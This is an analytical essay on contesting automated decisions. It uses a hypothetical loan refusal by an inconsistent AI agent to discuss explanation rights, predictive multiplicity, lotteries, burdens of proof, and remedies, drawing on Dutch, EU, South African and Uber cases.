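A lender could defend its guideline, its choice of agent and its error rates, and still have refused this applicant because of a debt that no longer existed. One wrong entry among thousands of files would hardly change any statistic, so only reasons specific to this file would reveal the error. Finding such errors is one of the interests behind Vredenburgh's right to explanation. Babic and colleagues also mention that a patient who is refused care may be owed a morally sensible account as a matter of respect, even if it cannot change the outcome.

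Pamuk replies that explanations given to individuals can increase an institution's power over them. A child protection agency might tell parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or stopped drinking. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and could not judge whether the demands made sense. Kroll adds that an individual right to explanation would not reveal unfairness between groups and might not help people understand the decisions made about them.

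The volume of decisions is also a problem. Nobody expects a justification for every trade that a financial algorithm makes. Babic and colleagues would require justifications for sensitive decisions about scarce goods, such as medical care. For decisions of moderate importance, people could apply for a justification but would not receive one automatically.

These replies show that individual reasons are insufficient, but not that people can do without them. Pamuk's parents received instructions, whereas a justification would have to defend the agency's decision in terms they could dispute. A loan also matters more to the applicant than a single trade does to an investor, and so few applicants complain that a lender could answer each one. Public and individual accounts expose different faults. A table of refusals by group can show that the agent refuses one group too often, which no applicant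 could tell from one file, but it would not reveal the paid-off debt.

### When equally good models disagree

Even when a lender gives a sound reason based on the applicant's file, the applicant may object that another, equally accurate model would have approved the loan. This problem is called predictive multiplicity. It differs from the reversal rate, which concerns repeated runs of one system. A scoring formula can reject an applicant on every run while an equally good formula always approves them.

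Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. Suppose each makes a yes-or-no decision about 100 applicants and gets ten wrong. They disagree on nobody if they misjudge the same ten people, and on 20 people if their mistakes don't overlap. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that separately trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. Here, that means they would disagree on about ten people and share about half of their mistakes. The decisions for the ten they disagree on could depend only on the random seed used in training.

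Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, measured disagreement in Swiss unemployment records. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on half of the available training data, and had each version pick the quarter of people it considered most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. They repeated this with three types of model:

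| Type of model | People picked by some versions but not all | Picks by a single model that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical formula | 6.8% | 63.1% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 15% | 64.3% |
| Single decision tree | 39% | 62.9% |

The three model types were about equally good at the task, but single decision trees exposed nearly six times as many people to disagreement as logistic regression. A lender therefore needs to compare disagreement as well as accuracy when it chooses a model. Disagreement can also be rare. When Han updated a credit-scoring formula with more data, decisions changed for 1.2% of applicants, although that test compared only two versions.

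*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies models that predict whether released prisoners will reoffend. It concludes that the number of good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, so the predictions may be much less arbitrary than worst-case calculations suggest.

An applicant cannot learn from an average whether their own case is affected. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) therefore proposes a measurement for each person. A developer trains many models, varying both the data and choices such as settings and random seeds, keeps the accurate ones, and checks whether their predictions for that person conflict. Varying only the data or only the settings would miss some conflicts.

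According to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), disagreement among good models may be a sign that a case is hard. A lender could send such cases to an employee, but the employee might follow whichever score they were shown. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) proposes a test of this in college admissions. Reviewers see a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. If applicants are admitted more often when reviewers see the more favourable score, human review has not removed the arbitrariness.

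### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision by a lender or employer usually wrongs nobody. Their argument depends on what "arbitrary" means. If it means unpredictable, applicants have an interest in being able to plan, but they have a right to predictability only if something creates it, such as a promise to use certain criteria. If it means unconstrained by rules, the complaint hardly applies to an algorithm. Even an algorithm that draws random numbers is reproducible at a higher level of abstraction. For example, an agent may refuse the same file in about the same share of runs in every batch.

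Creel and Hellman think "arbitrary" most plausibly means that the decision does not serve the lender's own aims, for example because its model rejects people who would have repaid. But an applicant who complains of this is assuming that the lender owes them a duty to pursue its profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason why it would. Refusing someone because of race wrongs them, but not because it is arbitrary.

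Creel and Hellman answer the objection that fairness requires treating like cases alike by arguing that people are alike only in relation to a purpose. If a factory hires one of two equally skilled workers and rejects the other, its selection method serves its purpose less well than it could, which again mainly harms the factory. This answer is more convincing for a private firm than for a benefits office, which exists to serve the people it decides about. Creel and Hellman limit their argument to areas where nothing dictates the criteria, and they exclude criminal justice.

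For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem begins when many institutions make the same mistake. Arbitrary criteria often come from accidents in the training data. One system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which a mobile scanner stamped on its images, because people with pneumonia were more likely to have been scanned on the way to hospital. A candidate rejected because of such a quirk in one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the same software, the quirk can exclude that candidate from a whole line of work. Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary criterion cannot provide. Creel and Hellman report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening service, HireVue. Competing products may have the same quirks if developers train them on the same data.

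By this reasoning, variation between runs can protect an applicant from being refused everywhere. Suppose ten lenders use the same agent, which refuses a particular applicant in 76% of runs, and each lender runs it once. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. If each lender instead followed the majority of five runs, the chance would be about 38%. If the agent refused the applicant in every run, all ten lenders would refuse.

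### Lotteries for scarce goods

Jain and colleagues think fairness sometimes requires chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to something if they are owed it for reasons of fairness. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives each a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving the kidney. If the claims are slightly unequal, the chances should be too. Patients whose claims rest on survival probabilities of 51% and 49% would have a 51% and a 49% chance of receiving the kidney.

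Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that weighted lotteries give bad results when claims are very unequal. If two patients have survival probabilities of 99% and 1%, the weaker patient would win one draw in a hundred, and the other would then lose a 99% chance of survival. Jain and colleagues agree and propose a partial lottery. For example, if 80 people apply for 20 places on a training course, the ten strongest applicants get places outright, the next twenty enter a weighted draw for the other ten places, and the remaining fifty are rejected.

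They also tested a draw limited to people on whom the 11 versions of their model disagreed. Someone picked by eight versions would enter with a weight of 8/11. Compared with always choosing the highest scores, the draw lowered the share of correct picks by only 0.2 percentage points for logistic regression and random forests, and by 1.4 points for decision trees. Jain and colleagues argue that some of that loss may not be real, because the scores were uncertain to begin with. In a widely used set of US census data, 95% of people have the same recorded characteristics as both high earners and low earners.

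Babic and colleagues could accept distributing scarce vaccines at random in an emergency, but they think it would be wrong to allocate organs that way in ordinary circumstances. They would instead compare the patients' needs and prospects. That comparison could rank the patients, but it would not answer Broome's question of why a slightly weaker claim should count for nothing.

Jain and colleagues restrict their argument to scarce goods for which people have competing claims. Randomising criminal verdicts would be unfair because a court must judge each defendant separately. Ordinary loans are similar if the lender has enough money for everyone it considers likely to repay. A lottery would be much easier to justify for a charity with twenty interest-free loans and eighty suitable applicants.

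### A refusal that reverses in 24% of runs

The agent that refused the applicant approved the same file in 24% of repeated runs. This rate alone does not establish whether the refusal was correct, wrong or one of two defensible answers. If the lender should have refused, the refusal was correct, and the fault lies in the loans the agent grants to others with similar files. If the lender should have approved, the agent gets this file wrong about three times in four. If both answers were defensible, chance decided between them.

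None of the positions described above was developed for this case, but each implies an answer:

| Position | Does the rate defeat the refusal? | What the lender would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Binns | Not by itself | A reason for letting chance decide that applicants with different values could accept |
| Babic and colleagues | No, if good reasons support both the refusal and the procedure | That the variation is more defensible than a penalty for red sports cars |
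| Pamuk, extended to private lenders | One file cannot settle it | How many applicants depend on chance, who they are and why the lender accepts this |
| Kroll | It casts doubt on the choice of agent | That the lender tested for the variation and had grounds to tolerate it |
| Reasons about one's own case | Yes, unless the lender can supply such a reason | Why this file supports refusal better than approval |
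| Creel and Hellman | No, with exceptions | That it had not promised consistent treatment, and that the applicant is not shut out everywhere |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes, if chance is the lender's only defence and the loans are not scarce | That the loans are scarce and the odds match the strength of each claim |

The lender's strongest defence comes from Creel and Hellman, but it fails if the lender told applicants that it would judge each file on its merits. The defence based on lotteries is weaker, because nobody designed the agent's odds to match the strength of applicants' claims, and an applicant with a better file might have a worse chance.

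Given the 24%, the lender therefore cannot argue that the file left no other option, although the figure does not prove that the refusal was wrong. A lender that promised to judge on the merits should have someone reassess the file and explain why the rest of it does or does not make up for a ratio of 41%. If the application is refused again, the applicant at least has a stated reason that they can dispute.

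### The comparison with human decision-makers

The employee who reassesses the file may be no more consistent than the agent. People also make up reasons after the event, and nobody can inspect what happens in a loan officer's brain. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore argue that demanding more from machines is a double standard.

Much evidence shows that people are inconsistent. In the experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, federal judges chose the wrong state's law almost half the time. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on 43 of them (26%). Babic and colleagues cite a study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, in which the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then recovered after a break. Critics have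 pointed out that the order of the cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, so hunger or fatigue may explain less of the drop than it first appears.

None of these figures is directly comparable with the agent's 24%, which comes from a single file close to the guideline. The lender could make a fair comparison by giving the same set of old files to several loan officers and to the agent. If the officers disagreed more often, that would be a reason to prefer the agent, but not a reason for this applicant to accept the refusal, because the more consistent procedure may still have misjudged the file.

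Loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one misjudges may succeed with another, whereas one widely used model can repeat its mistake everywhere. But Jain and colleagues do not regard human inconsistency as a substitute for a fair lottery, because social bias often concentrates the bad outcomes of that inconsistency on people from marginalised groups.

The complaint that algorithms are held to a higher standard than people is partly justified. Nobody expects a loan officer to explain what their neurons did, so it would be unreasonable to demand an account of every calculation inside a model. But it is fair to ask how often the agent reverses its decision when it reassesses the same file, even if nobody has that figure for the officer. This rate can be measured for the agent because it can assess a file 50 times without remembering it, while an officer would recognise the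 file the second time.

The standard for justifying a loan refusal should depend on what is at stake for the applicant, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A stricter standard for machines makes sense where they can clearly do better than people. The language models in Posner and Saran's test made no mistakes, so a court that used one of them would have no reason to accept the judges' error rate.

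## Settling a dispute over the decision

A judge, an ombudsman or a lender's own complaints reviewer rarely needs a full account of a disputed decision. If an applicant claims only that a debt in the file no longer exists, a bank statement may settle the matter, and nobody has to rerun the agent or defend the 40% guideline. The forum can save time by working in this order:

1. Find out what the person disputes: the facts, the rule, the way the institution applied it, or the use of an automated system at all.
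2. Request the evidence that answers that question.
3. If some of it is missing, decide which side bears the loss.
4. Choose a remedy that fits the fault.

### Matching the evidence to the dispute

| What the applicant disputes | Example | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I had already paid off that debt" | The credit report as the agent received it, and the applicant's bank statement |
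| The rule | "40% is too strict" | The policy of that day and the default figures behind it |
| The application of the rule | "You treated a guideline as a fixed limit" | The agent's results on files with the same ratio and strong points elsewhere |
| The use of the system | "No person looked at my file" | The approval entry: who approved, when, and what they had in front of them |

A complaint may misstate the real dispute. An applicant whose refusal letter gave no figures to check may write that the lender's AI is biased when the only fault is an outdated debt record. Asking first what is in dispute helps, since evidence on one question can be useless on another. The Dutch public health institute RIVM found that AERIUS, a program for calculating nitrogen pollution, worked correctly, but that some policy decisions to use higher emission figures in it lacked a justification. Proof that the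 program calculated correctly would not have answered an objection to those decisions.

Facts are usually the easiest thing to check, but a forum that finds a wrong entry still has to determine whether it changed the decision. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, mentions a Dutch noise assessment in which someone had entered a correction that the rules did not allow. The program ignored the entry, so it did not affect the result.

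A request should name the item and the date, such as "the credit report that the agent read on 14 September". A request for "all relevant data" could produce thousands of pages without that report. If the lender claims a trade secret, the forum can inspect the material itself, as the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### When evidence is missing

In most civil disputes, the party who makes a claim has to prove it. If an ombudsman applied this rule strictly to the refused loan, the applicant would have to prove what happened inside a system that only the lender and its host can examine, and the lender would benefit from keeping poor records.

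One alternative is to make the institution prove that it acted properly. The GDPR partly does this by requiring an organisation that handles personal data to be able to demonstrate that it complies with its principles. EU equality law has a precedent for opaque systems. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, women at a Danish company earned less on average than men, and nobody could work out why from the pay system. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove its pay practice did not discriminate.

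A forum can also draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing record would have harmed the party that failed to produce it. The strength of this inference depends on why the record is missing. Suppose an ombudsman reviews 100 refusals, of which 80 were sound and 20 were not. If lenders fail to produce the records of 5% of the sound refusals and 40% of the unsound ones, 12 records are missing, and 8 of those 12 refusals were unsound. A missing record is then good evidence against the lender. If a server failure instead destroys 10% of the records of sound and unsound refusals alike, 10 are missing, and 2 of those 10 refusals were unsound. That is the same share as among all 100, so a missing record is not evidence either way.

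The burden of proof can still fall on a lender that lost evidence innocently, if the lender is judged to have been better able than the applicant to preserve it. With either approach, the loss should affect only the question that the missing item would have answered, so losing a model version, for example, is no reason to doubt the credit report.

### The EU's presumption of defect

Legislation can also set in advance what a court must conclude when evidence is missing. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, does this for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software.

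Suppose the software in an insulin pump delivers too large a dose and harms a patient. Under Article 9, a patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the pump was defective. The court must also presume this if the pump obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.

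The duty to disclose would achieve little if the manufacturer had recorded nothing. The rule on safety requirements partly addresses this problem, since the preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging functions.

The patient still has to prove the injury and, normally, that the defect caused it. But the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely and proving them remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

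The Directive would not cover the refused loan. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, whereas the applicant has lost only money or an opportunity. According to the preamble, neither purely economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. An applicant who developed a recognised psychiatric illness after the refusal would have a stronger claim, but would have to show that the software lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claim would also normally be against the manufacturer, not a lender that merely used the software. This lender's agent was also already in use in September 2026, before the Directive applied.

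### Choices inside a calculation

On 17 May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on permits for farms near protected nature areas. Farms release ammonia, which deposits nitrogen on sensitive habitats. A national programme allowed some additional nitrogen, and the AERIUS software calculated whether a farm's plans fitted within that amount. Anyone could use the software for free, and 190 factsheets explained its results and data.

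Objectors could therefore repeat the calculation, but they could not find out where some of its figures came from. As Benhadi recounts, the program assumed that a certain percentage of farms would close, and nobody had shown how officials chose that percentage. Projects that deposited less than 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare a year needed no permit, and the calculations behind this limit were missing too.

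The court held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and on their own initiative, so that people could dispute them with reasons and judges could review the decisions that relied on them. Objectors did not first have to prove that a hidden assumption was wrong.

Williams and colleagues distinguish information that an operator "pushes" to the public from information that a challenger has to "pull" from the operator. The Council of State had already required the first kind in a 2015 case about noise from a ring road in Groningen. The minister admitted that an expert could not check the noise study from the published data, but argued that the objectors could have made an appointment to see the rest. The court replied that he should have attached the data to the report. If it was too large, he should have supplied it in another form, for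 instance digitally, and if that was impossible, the report should have stated where people could inspect it.

Late disclosure can sometimes repair the fault. In a similar noise case in 2016, the authority handed over the missing data during the proceedings, and the objector had two weeks to respond. The court found that the authority had prepared its decision carelessly but excused the defect. In the nitrogen case, the ministers also got a chance to fill the gaps, but disclosure could not save the programme. The Council of State had also asked the CJEU whether permits could rely on conservation measures that had not yet produced any benefit, and in 2019 the Council ruled that the programme could not serve as a basis for permits.

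These rulings bind only Dutch authorities, but an ombudsman could reasonably apply the same test to a private lender if the applicant disputed the 40% guideline. Publishing the guideline and the agent's instructions would not be enough, because the applicant would also need the default figures to argue that 40% was too low.

### A check that applicants could not correct

In South Africa, the dispute was about the facts a system used and the lack of any way to correct them. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. To find out who qualifies, the social security agency searches government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, for applicants' names. It also asks banks whether more than R624 has entered an applicant's account that month.

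The bank check counts money received regardless of why it arrived. Suppose someone earns R300 and receives another R400 to keep for her sister. Her income is well below the limit, but the total of R700 disqualifies her. Repeating the check would give the same result. Under the rules at the time, she also could not explain on appeal that she was keeping the R400 for her sister, because an appeal could not include evidence missing from the original application.

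In January 2025, Judge Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria declared both checks invalid. Both sides agreed that the databases were out of date, and the government had not contradicted sworn statements from people who had lost the grant because of this. The claimants also relied on a 2021 report suggesting that the system wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people (35%).

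Twala followed an earlier Constitutional Court ruling on the burden of proof, under which a government agency must explain why its social policy is reasonable, including which alternatives it considered. The social development ministry and its agency left much of that explanation to the National Treasury. Twala also inferred that the government kept the bank check to reduce the number of recipients. This inference is weaker than the rest of his ruling, because the government also had an interest in preventing fraud. The order did not depend on it, since a check that treats any deposit as income excludes eligible people whatever the government's motive.

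The government's appeal reached the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, the government's lawyers argued that the system covered about 15 million people and that processing them by hand would lead to "administrative paralysis". They conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude applicants, but said those applicants could appeal and have the information corrected.

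The claimants' figures cast doubt on this reply. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that they put the database error rate at 33% and the rejection rate on appeal at 99%. If databases wrongly exclude people at a rate anywhere near 33%, appeals that corrected the errors should succeed far more than 1% of the time, even if many of the people appealing have weak cases.

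Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the judges had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. Monthly bank checks were still running when the court heard the appeal, 19 months after the High Court had declared them invalid.

### Whether a person decided

The dispute between Uber and some of its drivers concerned the use of the system itself. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. European regulators do not accept a token review as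 human involvement.

In 2020 a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority took the case. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator. The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human intervention. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) dates these practices to 2018–2022.

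The decision may not stand. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber called the fine disproportionate, said that its policies include human reviews and announced an appeal. Uber would need more than a written policy to contest the finding. Records of how long each review took and when reviewers overruled the software would help.

The fine is for Uber's procedure and does not settle which drivers deserved to lose their accounts. Even a driver who had committed fraud could complain that no human had considered the case, so the authority did not have to find any driver innocent. The drivers receive none of the money and would have to claim compensation separately.

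### Comparing the remedies

South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that "the remedy must fit the injury", a line that Twala quotes. For automated decisions, the main options are:

| Remedy | The fault it fits | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human decision | A wrong fact or a misapplied rule in one file | Nobody has to explain the first decision |
| Quashing | An official decision with an invalid reason or procedure | The authority may reach the same result again |
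| Compensation | A loss that a new decision cannot reverse | The system may repeat the fault |
| Suspension of the system | A fault that affects many people | Those already affected still need a decision or payment |

A fresh human decision works only if the new decision-maker has the corrected file and can consider new evidence, which was not possible in South African grant appeals. Ideally, the decision-maker should not see the agent's recommendation, because they may simply follow it. If the applicant's situation has worsened since the original decision, they should assess it as it was on that date, or the lender could profit from its own delay.

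Rerunning the agent is not a sound way to settle a dispute over a loan, because if one approval were enough, applicants who complained more often would be more likely to get the loan. If the agent approves a file in 24% of runs, an applicant has a 56% chance of at least one approval in three reruns and a 75% chance in five.

Quashing an official decision cancels it but seldom gives the person what they applied for. When the Bombay court quashed the customs order against Quanta Logistics, the authorities still had to reconsider the matter. An ombudsman who set aside the loan refusal would also leave the application undecided, so an order to set aside a decision needs a deadline for the new one.

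Compensation requires an estimate of what would have happened without the fault. Suppose the applicant borrowed from another lender and paid €540 more in interest. If the evidence shows a 60% chance that a correct procedure would have led to approval, a legal system that compensates people for a lost chance would award €324. A system that requires only that approval was more likely than not would award the full €540. If the chance were 40%, the first system would award €216 and the second nothing. For a non-deterministic agent, repeated runs on the corrected file can supply this percentage if the original model still exists.

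Suspending a system can hurt people who depend on it. The South African Treasury argued that without a bank check, the grant would go to people who did not need it. The High Court left two other checks in place, the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire, but these are easier to cheat. A narrower order can reduce the harm. In Houston, the school district agreed only to stop dismissing teachers over scores they could not test. A lender could let employees decide the files between 38% and 42% while the agent handled the rest.

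### Whether a fresh decision is enough

Lenders and forums may both prefer a fresh human decision because it makes most of the evidence unnecessary. But it replaces the first decision without accounting for it. Suppose an outdated copy of the credit data led to 200 wrong refusals and five applicants complained. The lender could approve those five loans and never look for the cause, and the other 195 applicants would not learn that anything was wrong. Even the five might have lost money before their loans were approved.

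One argument for reassessing a case instead of investigating the original decision is that most people who complain want a sound decision. Uber was fined over its automated decisions six years after the drivers first complained, and someone whose grant application fails may need money for food this month. If the host has deleted the model, investigators might never find out why the agent refused a loan, whereas an employee can reassess the file in an afternoon.

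This reply is a good reason to order the fresh decision first, but not to close the case afterwards. The forum should continue if the person has a loss that the new decision cannot reverse, or if the same fault may have affected others. In either situation, the lender should not be able to end the case by approving the loan. A fresh decision is enough if neither condition applies, for example because an employee mistyped one figure and the lender corrected it within days.

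### The loan dispute with a complete record

In March 2027 an ombudsman starts reviewing the refusal of 14 September. The applicant complains that the file listed a debt of €200 a month that they had paid off on 20 August. They also complain that the agent counted a four-month employment gap against them, although they had been on parental leave, which must not count under the lender's policy. In its letter, the lender gave only the debt ratio of 41% as its reason.

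Suppose first that the decision record is complete and the host has preserved the model. A bank statement confirms the repayment. The record shows that the credit bureau entered the repayment on 5 September, but the agent read a copy the lender had stored in August, so the error was the lender's. The correct payments were €1,030 a month, or 34% of income.

The ombudsman then commissions tests from an expert, which show that the wrong debt decided the outcome. An unchanged replay reproduces the refusal word for word. When the expert corrects the debt and keeps the original random draws, the agent approves the loan. In 100 further runs on the corrected file, the agent refuses 4 times, compared with 76 times in 100 on the original.

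For the second complaint, the expert removes the employment gap and leaves the wrong debt in place. The original run still ends in refusal, and the agent refuses in 74 of 100 further runs. A difference of two could easily be chance. The test cannot exclude a small effect on the refusal rate, but this refusal did not depend on the gap.

The employee's review was also faulty. The approval entry shows that the employee confirmed the refusal after six seconds, without opening the credit report. This was a token review, so the applicant was entitled to human intervention under the GDPR.

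The ombudsman upholds the first complaint and rejects the second. A different employee must decide the application on the corrected file, without seeing the agent's recommendation. The lender must pay the applicant the €540 in extra interest and withdraw the refusal from any database it was reported to. It must also search for other applications that the agent assessed using outdated copies. Suspending the agent would be excessive, because the fault lay in the stored data and the lender can fix it by querying the bureau each time.

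### The same dispute without the model version

Suppose that the host withdrew the model for all customers in January and the lender has only the model's name, but the rest of the record survives. The ombudsman can still establish that the debt was wrong, that the true ratio was 34% and that the human review was a token one. These findings are enough for the ombudsman to order a fresh human decision, the correction of the databases and the search for other affected files.

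The ombudsman can no longer test whether the wrong debt caused the refusal. The lender argues that the agent might have refused anyway because of the employment gap. The host's current model refuses the corrected file in 6 of 100 runs, but this is weak evidence about the model that made the decision.

The lender should bear this uncertainty. It knew that customers might complain months later, and it could have archived an open-weight model or chosen a host that kept old versions. The applicant could do neither. The lender also gave the debt ratio as its only reason, and that reason was false. Since it cannot show that the error was harmless, it has to pay the €540. If the applicant had to prove the cause, they could argue that a ratio well inside the guideline made approval likely, but they could not support this with a test of the original model.

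The complaint about parental leave ends differently. The ombudsman could have rejected it with the complete record, but without that record it remains unproven. An adverse inference against the lender would be unfair, because the host withdrew the model from everyone and nothing suggests that the lender wanted to hide anything. The employee who decides the application again must disregard the gap, so the applicant loses little.

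Even if the debt figure had been correct, leaving only this complaint and the one about the token review, the ombudsman should order a fresh human decision, because the lender cannot show that it followed its own policy on parental leave. Compensation would go too far, since nobody has shown that the leave counted against the applicant. If compensation didn't require that proof, anyone could claim it once a host retired a model.

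The lost version does justify one additional order, requiring the lender's employees to decide applications close to the guideline themselves until the host guarantees to keep each version for as long as customers can complain.
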